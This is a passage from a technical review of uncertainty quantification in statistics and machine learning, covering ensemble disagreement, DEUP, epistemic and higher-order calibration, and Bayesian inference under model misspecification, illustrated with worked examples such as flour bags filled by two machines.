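Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider it safe to assume that h* ≈ f* for very flexible models. That leaves approximation uncertainty, which they expect to be high for neural networks when data are sparse.

Jiménez and colleagues, who include Waegeman, accept that the approximation error of such networks vanishes, but deny that the remaining error is all scatter. Small training sets force learners to regularise, for instance by penalising large weights or stopping training early, and this can pull every trained network in the same direction. The ridge regression in the previous section had the same problem. Its H contained f*, but the regression halved every slope on average, and repeating the fit on the same ten examples would give the same slope each time.

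These positions are compatible as far as H is concerned. Approximation uncertainty covers the whole distance from ĥ to h*, including any systematic error the ensemble members share, so we can't assume that their disagreement measures all of it.

In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) argue that training limits which functions a network can reach, so H depends on the optimiser, the stopping rule and the data as well as the architecture. By that definition, even very flexible networks are usually misspecified, but new examples in the right places can enlarge H. The networks that missed the oscillating curve then have an approximation error, whereas they would have an estimation error if H contained every function their weights can represent.

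More data can reduce this error, unlike the straight line's. The deep ensemble's average error fell from 0.147 with 100 examples to 0.100 with 500. Even with 500 examples, only about 35 inputs fall on the seven cycles below 0.2. The experiment shows that systematic error remains in a flexible model at these sample sizes, but we can't infer that it would remain with 50,000 examples.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* objects to the vocabulary itself. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for three quantities that can all differ: the average variance or entropy that a model's members give now, the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data, and the spread of the real outcomes. In the example with five networks, the members' average variance is 0.1708, while the variance of real outcomes is 0.01. A fourth quantity, the expected squared error, measures performance and is 0.17.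 Only the members' average variance can be computed from the model alone, so the paper says models must be checked against outside data.

An inaccurate measure may still be useful. The same paper examines the entropy version of disagreement, which many researchers use to choose the next examples to label. In its experiments, this measure poorly estimated how much uncertainty further data would eventually remove, and total entropy did better. Yet learners that chose examples by disagreement made better predictions. The paper's explanation is that choosing the next example depends on what the model would learn in the short run.

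### Epistemic calibration

In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) replies to Jiménez and colleagues with a test that an ensemble can pass. An ensemble of binary classifiers gives each input a distribution Ψ over probabilities instead of a single probability. Hoarau calls a method *epistemically calibrated* if, among all cases with the same Ψ, the frequency of positive outcomes equals the mean of Ψ. Ordinary calibration groups cases only by the mean of Ψ.

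Suppose all members of an ensemble predict 0.7 for half of the cases. For the other half, the members are split evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, so the mean is also 0.7. If 80 per cent of the unanimous cases and 60 per cent of the disputed ones turn out positive, the overall frequency is 70 per cent, so ordinary calibration is perfect but epistemic calibration fails for both kinds of case.

Hoarau also states the condition in terms of variance. Let r be the frequency of positive outcomes among cases with the same Ψ. The members' average squared distance from r is

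(r − mean of Ψ)² + variance of Ψ

so it equals the variance exactly when r equals the mean. His main theorem follows quickly. In an epistemically calibrated method, the variance contains no information about the outcome beyond what the mean already contains, and so it cannot encode bias. Hoarau considers this complementary to the earlier paper. In his reading, Jiménez and colleagues show that bias prevents us from estimating epistemic uncertainty globally, while a method that passes his test can be trusted locally.

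As Hoarau notes, r is an average over all cases with the same Ψ, not the true probability at one input, so an ensemble can pass even when every forecast is wrong. Suppose an ensemble ignores the interaction between bolts and nuts, and every member gives every joint a 0.5 chance of loosening. Half the joints loosen, the variance is zero, and the ensemble passes, although each forecast is off by 0.4. If half the members predicted 0.4 and the other half 0.6, the ensemble would also pass, with a variance of 0.01. Passing shows that the average forecast is right within each group of cases with the same Ψ, but not that the variance is the right size or that the cases in a group have the same true probability.

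Epistemic calibration is also harder to measure than ordinary calibration, because the groups depend on every member's forecast at once. A grid with ten intervals per member would have ten billion cells for ten members, so Hoarau uses clustering to form about 100 groups instead. He applied the test to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with one yes-or-no task per category. Random forests had errors of 0.03 to 0.04, and deep ensembles had errors of about 0.01 or less. Bayesian logistic regression was the only method limited to linear boundaries. Its error was 0.24 for trucks but rounded to zero for the other nine categories, so a method with a restricted H can evidently pass the test.

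### Predicting the excess loss directly

Measuring systematic error requires a comparison with something outside the ensemble. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) shows this for classification. The excess risk at an input depends on the true distribution, which is unknown, so Bayesian methods substitute the ensemble members' forecasts for that distribution. If the average forecast replaces both the true and the predicted distribution, the estimated excess risk is zero by construction. The other substitutions compare members with one another or with their average, so they measure disagreement.

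We also cannot simply train a network to output its own epistemic uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out that the data contain outcomes but no examples of correct uncertainty. Suppose a learner sees seven heads in ten tosses and must give a distribution over the coin's probability of heads. If its loss is the average log loss over that distribution, it minimises the loss by putting all the weight on 0.7. It would do the same after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, so the uncertainty it reports does not depend on how many tosses it has seen. Adding a prior prevents this, but the prior then influences how much uncertainty the learner expresses.

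DEUP, short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, uses errors on data that the predictor has not seen. In the simplest version, Lahlou and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train a predictor f̂ on the training set.
2. Compute its loss on each case in a held-out set.
3. Train a second model, e(x), to predict that loss from the input.
4. Subtract an estimate a(x) of the loss due to noise.

Under squared loss, e(x) and an ensemble's variance output both estimate σ²(x) + (f*(x) − f̂(x))². The difference is that a(x) is then subtracted from e(x). If a(x) is accurate, this leaves the squared error (f*(x) − f̂(x))², whether that error comes from a restricted H, regularisation or a small sample.

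The noise must be estimated from something other than the fitted variance. With the five networks, the held-out loss of the average prediction would be about 0.17. Subtracting the true noise of 0.01 gives the correct 0.16, but subtracting the ensemble's own noise estimate, 0.1708, leaves roughly zero. Lahlou and colleagues consider three situations. In some simulations, the noise is known to be zero. If someone can observe several outcomes at the same input, as biologists do when they replicate an assay, the variance among those outcomes estimates the noise. Otherwise, the user can set a(x) to zero and treat e(x) as a cautious upper estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This estimate can still rank inputs if the noise is similar everywhere, but if the noise varies, the noisiest inputs may rank highest.

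When each example is expensive, it is hard to spare any for a held-out set, and errors on the training set usually understate the error on new data. When a learner acquires examples one at a time, Lahlou and colleagues record the current predictor's error on each new example before adding it to the training set. Because the predictor keeps changing, they also give the error model features that reflect the current training set, such as the density of examples near x and the variance from a Gaussian process or an ensemble. The error model can then use ensemble disagreement to help predict the error, instead of taking disagreement as the error estimate.

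They illustrate this with a Gaussian process fitted to points at the two ends of an interval. Its uncertainty in the middle was much too small. After it was refitted with five extra points, its standard deviation was almost zero everywhere, so it would not lead a learner to explore the middle. DEUP used the errors to learn how much too low the original variances were, and its estimates in the middle were more reasonable.

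The error model is also a learned predictor, with its own hypothesis space and finite sample. A single squared error is a very noisy measure of the expected loss at an input, so the model has to pool information from many held-out cases. On the oscillating curve, only about 7% of held-out cases would fall where the networks did worst.

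## A Bayesian posterior over the wrong family of models

Many researchers treat a deep ensemble as a rough approximation to a Bayesian posterior, which spreads probability over the members of H instead of selecting one. In simple cases we can write down the exact posterior, so none of the error comes from imperfect training. Even then, the posterior can concentrate almost entirely on a prediction that is badly wrong, because it measures only how plausible each member of H is relative to the others.

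### Flour bags from two machines

A mill fills flour bags on two machines. One underfills bags by 2 grams on average and the other overfills them by 2 grams on average, and each machine's errors have a standard deviation of 1 gram. Each bag is equally likely to come from either machine, and nothing on it shows which. An inspector who doesn't know there are two machines records Y, the error in each bag's weight in grams. The true distribution of Y is an equal mixture of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), where N(m, v) is a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The inspector's model is N(θ, 1), with θ unknown.

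A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over θ that expresses what she believes before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at each θ by the likelihood, which is the probability density of the data under that θ, and rescales the result so that it totals one. This gives the *posterior*. To forecast the next bag, she averages N(θ, 1) over the posterior, which gives the *posterior predictive* distribution. With a flat prior, which favours no value of θ, and n bags whose errors average ȳ, these are:

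- posterior for θ: N(ȳ, 1/n)
- posterior predictive for the next bag: N(ȳ, 1 + 1/n)

The true mean error is zero, so the posterior narrows onto θ = 0. After 10,000 bags, the central 95 per cent credible interval for θ is ȳ ± 0.02 grams, and the predictive distribution is almost exactly N(0, 1). Under that distribution, an error of more than 2 grams in either direction has a probability of 4.6 per cent, but about half the bags have an error that large.

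This example has no inputs, so under log loss f* is the true distribution of Y, and h* is N(0, 1). Their expected losses are 2.05 and 3.42 nats, so the approximation error is 1.37 nats. On average, the posterior predictive's loss exceeds that of h* by ½ ln(1 + 1/n) nats, which is 0.005 nats after 100 bags. Almost all of the avoidable loss comes from restricting the models to H, and the posterior's width does not reflect that loss.

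The interval is too narrow even if the target is θ = 0. The model gives ȳ a variance of 1/n, but Y actually has a variance of 1 + 2² = 5, so the variance of ȳ is 5/n. The interval ȳ ± 1.96/√n therefore contains zero in only about 62 per cent of samples, however many bags the inspector weighs.

### Where the posterior settles

Under log loss, the extra expected loss from forecasting q when the true distribution is p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

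KL(p‖q) = E[ln p(Y) − ln q(Y)], with Y drawn from p

So h* is the member of H with the smallest divergence from the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior for a wrong model ends up confined to a set of parameter values, which in regular problems is the single KL-closest value. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) gave conditions under which the posterior also concentrates near the closest points in infinite-dimensional models.

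Berk also showed that the set can contain several points and that the posterior need not converge within it. Suppose the inspector knows about both machines but wrongly believes that only one was running. Her H has two members, N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), which are equally far from the truth. The log of the posterior odds between them is four times the sum of the errors, and that sum tends to get further from zero as n grows. After 100 bags, the odds exceed 1,000 to 1 for one machine or the other in about 94 per cent of samples. If she kept weighing bags, the favoured machine would change again and again.

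The first version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a similar example with a fair coin and two hypotheses. One is that the probability of heads is 0.2, and the other is that it is 0.8. If 55 of 100 tosses are heads, the posterior favours 0.8 by a million to one.

When there is a single closest value θ*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, describe the posterior's shape in large samples. Let V be the second derivative of the KL divergence at θ*, which measures how sharply the fit worsens away from θ*. Let Λ be the covariance of the score, the derivative of the log density with respect to θ at θ*. Then approximately

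- covariance of the posterior = V⁻¹/n
- covariance of the maximum-likelihood estimate across samples = V⁻¹ΛV⁻¹/n

Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich covariance. The formula Σ⁻¹QΣ⁻¹/n for the straight line's coefficients has the same form. If the model is correct, Λ equals V and the two covariances agree, so credible intervals work as confidence intervals. For the flour bags, V is 1 and Λ is 5.

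Kleijn and van der Vaart use the same model, N(θ, 1), to show that coverage can be too high or too low. If the true variance were 1/4 instead of 5, the 95 per cent interval would contain the true mean in 99.99 per cent of samples. If the true variance were large enough, coverage would be close to zero.

### Another scoring rule, another best member

When H does not contain the true distribution, which member is best can depend on the strictly proper scoring rule used. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that the log loss grows without limit as the forecast density at the observed outcome approaches zero, so outcomes in the tails strongly influence the choice.

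For the flour bags, compare the log loss with the quadratic score, the counterpart of the Brier loss for continuous outcomes:

S(q, y) = ∫ q(u)² du − 2q(y)

The integral is the same for every N(θ, 1), so the best member has the highest average density at the outcomes. That average is proportional to

exp(−(θ − 2)²/4) + exp(−(θ + 2)²/4)

which is highest where θ = 2 tanh θ, at about ±1.92. The quadratic score penalises a very unlikely outcome hardly more than a moderately unlikely one, so it favours a forecast that fits one machine well and ignores the other. The log loss chooses the compromise at zero, which fits neither.

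| | Excess log loss | Excess quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 1.37 | 0.218 |
| θ = ±1.92 | 3.20 | 0.138 |

Bayes' rule uses the log loss implicitly, because the likelihood is the exponential of minus the total log loss. Replacing the log loss with another loss gives a *Gibbs posterior*. With the quadratic score, two values would be equally good under a Gibbs posterior, as in the case where the inspector thinks only one machine was running.

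The best-fitting member of the family may also not be the quantity that a decision needs. The inspector can use θ = 0 to estimate the total weight of a large shipment, since it is the true average error, but it is of little use for counting badly filled bags. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, study this problem in economics, where the quantity of interest might be the average effect of a treatment and the best-fitting parameter of a wrong model might be something else. They assume that the distribution of the data is fully known, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from misspecification. For a natural class of priors, they find that beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting value only when the prior implies that misspecification is negligible, and that small changes to the prior can prevent this concentration. They propose intervals that widen as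 the model's best fit gets worse, whereas the inspector's interval depends only on n.

### A posterior that moves towards worse models

The inspector's posterior at least settles on h*. With a larger H, it may take far more data to do so. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in the published version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested Bayesian linear regression with 51 nested models, which used between 0 and 50 features. Only the first four features mattered:

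Y = 0.1(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise

In the control runs, the noise variance was 1/40 for every example, as the models assumed. In the other runs, a coin toss made about half the examples "easy", with every feature and the outcome exactly zero. The remaining examples had a noise variance of 1/20, so the average was still 1/40. Every model was therefore wrong to assume a constant variance, but the true mean was still linear in four features, so H contained f* for squared loss.

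In the control runs, the posterior identified the right features and predicted well. In the runs with easy examples, it shifted towards models with many useless features and underestimated its squared error. According to the 2014 version, the squared error averaged over roughly the first 100 examples was about three times that of h*. The posterior eventually recovered, but this took much more data with 100 features than with 50.

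A small noise variance gives the easy examples a very high density, because the forecast for them is narrow and centred on zero. A model with spare coefficients can fit the ordinary training examples closely enough to make a small variance plausible. Each such model predicts new ordinary examples badly, but the models' forecasts for those examples differ, so the average forecast is wide for ordinary examples and narrow for easy ones. The true noise has this pattern, and no single member of H can reproduce it.

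Averaging therefore improved the log loss but worsened the squared error. A theorem of Barron's shows that the average log loss of successive Bayesian forecasts exceeds that of h* by at most a small term, here of order (log n)/n, even if every model is wrong. In one run, the Bayesian forecasts had beaten h* by a total of more than 30 nats after about 90 examples. If the model and prior were right, the probability of this would be below e⁻³⁰, so such a result is a strong warning of misspecification. However, an analyst cannot compute this margin without knowing h*.

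Despite the word "inconsistency" in their title, Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrate the problem by simulation. They do not prove that the posterior would keep failing as the data grow, though they suspect it would with infinitely many features. They call their design "evilly chosen", but a smaller effect remained when the easy examples varied slightly around zero.

### Tempering

One remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power w before applying Bayes' rule. With w below 1, the data count for less and the posterior is wider. For the flour bags, the *tempered* posterior is N(ȳ, 1/(wn)), and w = 1/5 gives it the correct variance of 5/n. The inspector could find this value by dividing the model's variance, 1, by the variance of her sample.

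| | 95% interval, n = 100 | Coverage of θ = 0 | Probability of an error over 2 g, n = 100 | Same, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | ȳ ± 0.20 | 62% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Tempered, w = 1/5 | ȳ ± 0.44 | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Truth | | | 50% | 50% |

The forecast probabilities assume that ȳ is zero. Tempering corrects the interval for θ but hardly affects the forecast, because each member of H still has a variance of 1 and the tempered posterior still narrows onto θ = 0, though more slowly.

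Jewson also points out that a single w cannot, in general, correct every parameter. Suppose the inspector also estimates the variance, using the model N(θ, s²). The best member is now N(0, 5), which cuts the approximation error from 1.37 to 0.17 nats and raises the forecast probability of an error over 2 grams to 37 per cent. The posterior variance of θ is about 5/n, which is correct, so the right w for θ is 1. The posterior variance of s² is about 50/n, but the estimate's actual sampling variance is only 18/n, because the weights have lighter tails than a Gaussian with variance 5. A 95 per cent interval for s² therefore covers the best value in 99.9 per cent of samples, and correcting it would require a w of about 2.8. Methods that use the full sandwich covariance can adjust each parameter separately.

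Grünwald's *SafeBayes* algorithm sets w for a different purpose, to make the posterior concentrate near h*. For each w on a grid, it goes through the data in order, computes the log loss of each member of H on the next example, and averages these losses over the current posterior. It then picks the w with the lowest total. Scoring the average forecast instead would favour the mixtures that caused the trouble, and Grünwald and van Ommen found that choosing w that way failed. SafeBayes itself predicted far better than ordinary Bayes in the runs with easy examples and almost as well in the control runs. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material that it cannot solve some problems with misspecified models.

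### Averaging several models

Another response to doubts about H is to use several hypothesis spaces. Bayesian model averaging gives each one a prior probability, updates it by Bayes' rule and averages their forecasts, using the updated probabilities as weights. Its usual justification assumes an *M-closed* problem, in which one candidate is correct but the analyst doesn't know which. The weights then tend to converge on the correct candidate. In an *M-open* problem, none of the candidates is correct.

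The weights usually converge on one candidate in M-open problems as well. The inspector who compared N(−2, 1) with N(2, 1) was averaging two models, but after 100 bags her average was almost always indistinguishable from one of them, even though the true distribution is an equal mixture of the two. Bayes' rule doesn't converge on that mixture because it weights each model by the probability that it produced all the bags, and the candidates don't include the possibility that each model produced half.

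In *stacking*, the analyst chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the best score on data the models did not train on. For the inspector's two candidates, the weights approach one half each and the excess loss approaches zero. The weights need not converge on a single candidate, because they are not probabilities that a model is true.

The result depends on which distributions the candidates can form when mixed. If the candidates were N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), equal weights would still be best, but the mixture's excess loss would be 0.47 nats, compared with 1.87 for either model alone.

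### Scoring the averaged prediction

In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea within a single family, so that θ itself receives a distribution that suits prediction. They start from the fact that the ordinary posterior solves an optimisation problem. Among all distributions Q over θ, it minimises

(1/n) Σ ∫ −ln p_θ(yᵢ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q‖prior)/n

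The first term is the average loss of the members, and the second penalises departures from the prior. For the flour bags with a flat prior, the objective for a Gaussian Q with mean ȳ and variance v is v/2 − (ln v)/(2n) plus a constant. This is smallest at v = 1/n. Only the penalty keeps Q from shrinking to a point, and it weakens as n grows.

The predictively oriented posterior moves the integral inside the logarithm:

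(1/n) Σ −ln [∫ p_θ(yᵢ) dQ(θ)] + KL(Q‖prior)/n

Its first term is the loss of the averaged forecast. With plenty of data, the first terms approach these values for two choices of Q:

| Q | Average loss of the members | Loss of the averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All mass at 0 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Half at −2, half at 2 | 5.42 | 2.05 |

The ordinary posterior favours the first row because each machine's distribution alone is a very poor forecast for the other machine's bags. The new posterior favours the second row, where the averaged forecast is the true distribution and its loss equals the Bayes risk. No other Q gives that forecast, so as n grows the new posterior concentrates around −2 and 2, with half its mass near each. In finite samples, the penalty spreads the mass out around those values.

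The spread now describes variation from bag to bag, not doubt about a single θ shared by all the bags, which more data would settle. If the inspector read it as doubt about a shared θ, she would conclude that a shipment of 1,000 bags is about 2 kilograms overweight or underweight, when the total error is close to zero. She should use the averaged forecast for each bag separately.

McLatchie and colleagues argue that scientists already think of uncertainty in this way. The standard model of cosmology predicts a rate of expansion that some measurements contradict, and more of the same measurements do not make cosmologists more confident in the model. They prove that if some mixture of members scores better than every single member, then with enough data the new posterior forecasts better on average than the corresponding Bayesian or Gibbs posterior. If a mixture matches the truth exactly, which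 they call *convex recovery*, the forecasts converge to the truth and their intervals have the right coverage in the limit. These theorems assume independent data and a heavier penalty, divided by about √n instead of n.

The new posterior can still concentrate on a wrong model. Suppose the mill had a single machine whose errors followed N(0, 1/4), while the inspector's model remained N(θ, 1). Mixing over θ could only widen a forecast that is already too wide, so the posterior would concentrate at θ = 0. McLatchie and colleagues call this *trivial* misspecification, even though the forecast would put the probability of an error over 1 gram in either direction at 32 per cent, when the true probability is 4.6 per cent. So while a posterior that stays spread out is evidence that H is wrong, one that narrows is only weak evidence that H is right.

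### Experiments and costs

McLatchie and colleagues first tested convex recovery on a classification problem with 1,000 points spread evenly over a square. Labels were always 0 in the top-left quadrant, always 1 in the bottom-right, and decided by a fair coin in the other two. Logistic regression has one straight boundary, and the Bayesian posterior concentrated on one that gave overconfident forecasts in the coin-toss quadrants. The new posterior recovered the pattern almost exactly. It can do this by averaging a classifier that splits left from right with one that splits top from bottom. The two agree in the quadrants with fixed labels, and their predictions average to 0.5 in the others.

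The experiment on real data was to predict the redshift of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their brightness at different wavelengths. The distribution of redshifts has a long tail, which a regression with Gaussian noise cannot match. The new posterior had better coverage and a lower log loss than the Bayesian posterior in cross-validation. The Bayesian intervals covered too few outcomes at stated levels above 90 per cent, where the tail matters most.

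They also fitted a logistic curve to 5,988 putts by professional golfers, using only the distance to the hole. The new posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, and they suggest that there may be two groups of golfers. The data are weak evidence for this because each putt either goes in or does not, so its score depends only on the average probability of success at that distance. Two groups with different logistic curves would score the same as one group whose curve is not logistic. A similar doubt applies to their model of Boston house prices, where the new posterior also had two peaks and predicted better. The dataset records every median price above $50,000 as $50,000, which created the second cluster of prices.

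The method requires a lot of computation. The posterior has no formula even for simple models, so McLatchie and colleagues approximate it by moving many interacting copies of θ together until they settle. They describe simple versions of the method as infeasible for models with many parameters, and the user must tune several settings. The choice of scoring rule also matters when no mixture matches the truth. For example, if a few bags had wildly wrong recorded weights, they would expect the log loss to give a very different posterior from a score that limits the influence of outliers.

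The method also loses coherent updating. With Bayes' rule, the inspector can use Monday's posterior as the prior for Tuesday's bags and get the same result as if she had analysed both days together, so she can discard Monday's records. This doesn't work with the loss of an averaged forecast, because how much a given θ contributes to fitting one bag depends on where the rest of Q lies, and every new bag can change that. She would therefore need Monday's records again on Tuesday evening.

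## Several labels for each input: telling noise from a poor model

An ensemble's estimate of noise can include its own error, and a posterior can concentrate on a bad forecast. Both are usually fitted to data with one outcome per input, and no method can separate noise from approximation error in such data without making assumptions. A second, independent outcome for the same input makes them much easier to separate.

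### Two explanations for the same data

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. The model assigns a probability of 0.5 to every scan in a large group. Each scan may be ambiguous, with a doctor equally likely to label it either way, or half the scans may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. Under 0–1 loss, the Bayes risk for the group is 0.5 in the first case and zero in the second.

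If each scan appears once, with one label, the data can look the same in both cases. Suppose that in the second case a coin toss fixed the correct label of every possible scan in advance. A sample of different scans then pairs each scan with a coin toss, as in the first case. Any estimate of the Bayes risk from that sample has the same distribution in both cases, so its expected error must be at least 0.25 in one of them. Regression has the same problem, because points scattered around a smooth curve could also lie exactly on a very jagged one.

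Repeated scans would reveal the difference, so this argument needs a larger pool of scans for each larger sample. *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* (Antos, Devroye and Györfi, 1999) proves a stronger result in which the distribution stays fixed. For any method of estimating the Bayes error, which is the Bayes risk under 0–1 loss, the estimate converges arbitrarily slowly for some distributions, so no rate can be guaranteed, as in Devroye's theorem about classifiers. *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues, 2003) extends this to squared loss. Some estimates, such as a consistent classifier's error on fresh data, do converge for every distribution, but without further assumptions nobody can say how close they are at a given sample size.

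### What a second label adds

Suppose two doctors label each scan independently. The true probability could be 0.5 for every scan, or it could be 0.9 for half the scans and 0.1 for the other half, as with the factory's joints.

| | Every scan 0.5 | Half 0.9, half 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "cast" | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Both say "no cast" | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| They disagree | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The doctors agree half the time in the first case and 82 per cent of the time in the second. If a scan's true probability is p, both doctors say "cast" with probability p². The average of p² in the second case is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance of the true probabilities:

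Var(p) = 0.41 − 0.5² = 0.16

This is the grouping loss under squared loss, which could not be measured with a single label per input. Half the disagreement rate is 0.09, which estimates the average of p(1 − p), the Bayes risk under squared loss. With 1,000 pairs, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.006, and it requires no assumption about how p varies from scan to scan.

### The lack-of-fit test

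Statisticians have long used repeated outcomes to check regression models. Suppose the analyst who fitted a straight line to a parabola can choose her inputs, and takes two measurements at each of three values:

| x | Outcomes | Mean | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 0 | −0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

The squared residuals add up to 1.453. SAS's *The REG Procedure*, part of a statistics package's manual, gives the formula that splits this sum in two:

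- Pure error is the sum of squared distances between the outcomes and the mean at their own input, here 0.12.
- Lack of fit is the sum of squared distances between those means and the line, counted once per outcome, here 1.333.

Six outcomes minus three means leaves 3 degrees of freedom for pure error, so the noise variance is about 0.12/3 = 0.04, whether or not the line is right. Three means minus two coefficients leaves 1 degree of freedom for lack of fit. If the true relationship were straight, 1.333/1 would estimate the same noise variance, but it is 33 times as large as 0.04. With Gaussian noise of constant variance, a straight relationship would produce a ratio this high about 1 per cent of the time. An analyst who ignored the repeats would divide 1.453 by 4 and report a noise variance of 0.36.

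The test covers only the inputs with repeats, so it would miss a curve that bends away from the line between those inputs. Penn State's *The Lack of Fit F-test When There Are Replicates* adds that repeats become harder to obtain as the number of predictors grows. Two trips in the taxi data would rarely match on all 14 features.

### Predicting pairs of labels

Two people can easily label the same photograph, but two labels are weak evidence about any single photograph. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to pool this evidence across inputs. The model predicts the first person's label, then predicts the second person's label given the first person's label. They compare this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it.

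Let q be the model's probability for a label, and q′ its probability for the same label the second time, given that the first person chose it. The estimated variance of the true probability is

V = q(q′ − q)

For the mixed scans, q′ = 0.41/0.5 = 0.82 and V = 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. If every scan were ambiguous, the first label would not help, so q′ would stay at 0.5 and V would be zero.

Johnson and colleagues prove that the predicted pairs are calibrated if and only if the model has the correct mean and covariance of the true probabilities within each group of inputs it cannot tell apart. When the pairs are calibrated, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at least 95 per cent of inputs with a given V have a true probability within √(V/0.05) of the forecast. This margin is 0.1 for V = 0.0005, but for V = 0.16 it exceeds 1, so the bound rules out no probability.

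For two classes, Johnson and colleagues can also use held-out pairs of labels to correct a miscalibrated model. If the two labels are y₁ and y₂, coded 0 or 1, the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) has expected value (p − q)² at each input, because the noise in the two labels is independent. DEUP's squared errors also contained the noise variance, which Lahlou and colleagues had to estimate separately. Johnson and colleagues use the products to rescale V, and the resulting intervals are valid for any distribution.

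They tested pair prediction on CIFAR-10H, which has labels from about 50 people for each of the 10,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set. They treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability, and kept half the photographs for evaluation. In a harder version, they scrambled the middle of each picture and added extra classes. The table compares each method's estimated variance with its actual squared error, both summed over classes. SNGP is a network whose output layer approximates a Gaussian process.

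| Method | Reported variance | Squared error | Reported, harder task | Squared error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder task, but its reported variance did not change. The estimate from pair prediction followed the error closely. Adding pair prediction to SNGP did not change its accuracy on the original task.

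The method also works when the label is a whole sentence. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π and used q/q′ as a confidence score. If the model is calibrated, the share of false statements is at most one minus the average score. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, "That's an even number" scored 0.53 and a statement that spelled out "seven" scored 0.09. A calibrated model's scores never exceed 1, but a few here reached about 10,000, mostly after malformed sentences.

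### More than two labels

Two labels determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities, which is not enough for every loss. Compare these groups of scans:

- Group A: half have a true probability of 0.9 and half 0.1.
- Group B: 32 per cent have a probability of 1, 32 per cent have 0, and 36 per cent have 0.5.

The label probability has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16 in both groups, so pairs of labels have the same frequencies. Group A has a lower Bayes error than group B (0.10 against 0.18) but a higher Bayes risk under log loss (0.325 nats against 0.250). Three labels per scan would not separate the groups either, because both distributions are symmetric around 0.5. Four labels would, because they split two against two for 5 per cent of scans in A and 13.5 per cent in B.

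Ahdritz and colleagues develop a general theory for any number of labels. A *k-snapshot* is a set of k independent labels for one input. A second-order predictor outputs a distribution over probability forecasts. It is *higher-order calibrated* if the true label probabilities of all inputs with the same output follow that distribution. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty over those inputs, and its epistemic uncertainty equals the average divergence of their true probabilities from the group's mean. The proof requires no assumptions about the data.

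This condition is much stronger than Hoarau's epistemic calibration, which needs only one label per input. An ensemble whose members are split between 0.4 and 0.6 for every joint meets Hoarau's condition but not this one, because the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9.

Nobody observes the true probabilities, so Ahdritz and colleagues define a version of higher-order calibration that can be checked with snapshots. A predictor is *kth-order calibrated* if, within each group of inputs with the same output, its predicted distribution of k-snapshots matches the real one. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and Johnson and colleagues studied k = 2. A kth-order calibrated predictor is within ℓ/(2√k) of full higher-order calibration, where ℓ is the number of possible labels. This gap is a Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the predicted probabilities would have to move to match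 the true ones. With two possible labels and 100 people labelling each scan, the bound is 0.1.

A small k is enough for some purposes, because k labels per input determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ. The Bayes risk under squared loss depends only on the first two averages, so k = 2 is enough. Entropy is not a polynomial in p, so estimating it more accurately requires a larger k.

They achieve kth-order calibration by adjusting an existing classifier:

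1. Divide the inputs into groups according to the classifier's forecasts.
2. Collect N snapshots from each group.
3. Turn each snapshot into a forecast, so that seven "cast" labels out of ten become 0.7.
4. For a new input, output the whole collection of forecasts from its group, equally weighted.

To bring the distance within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ 2(S ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε²

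where S is the number of different snapshots possible, ignoring the order of the labels. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Possible labels | k | S | Snapshots per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 2 | 55 | 8,200 |
| 10 | 10 | 92,378 | 13 million |

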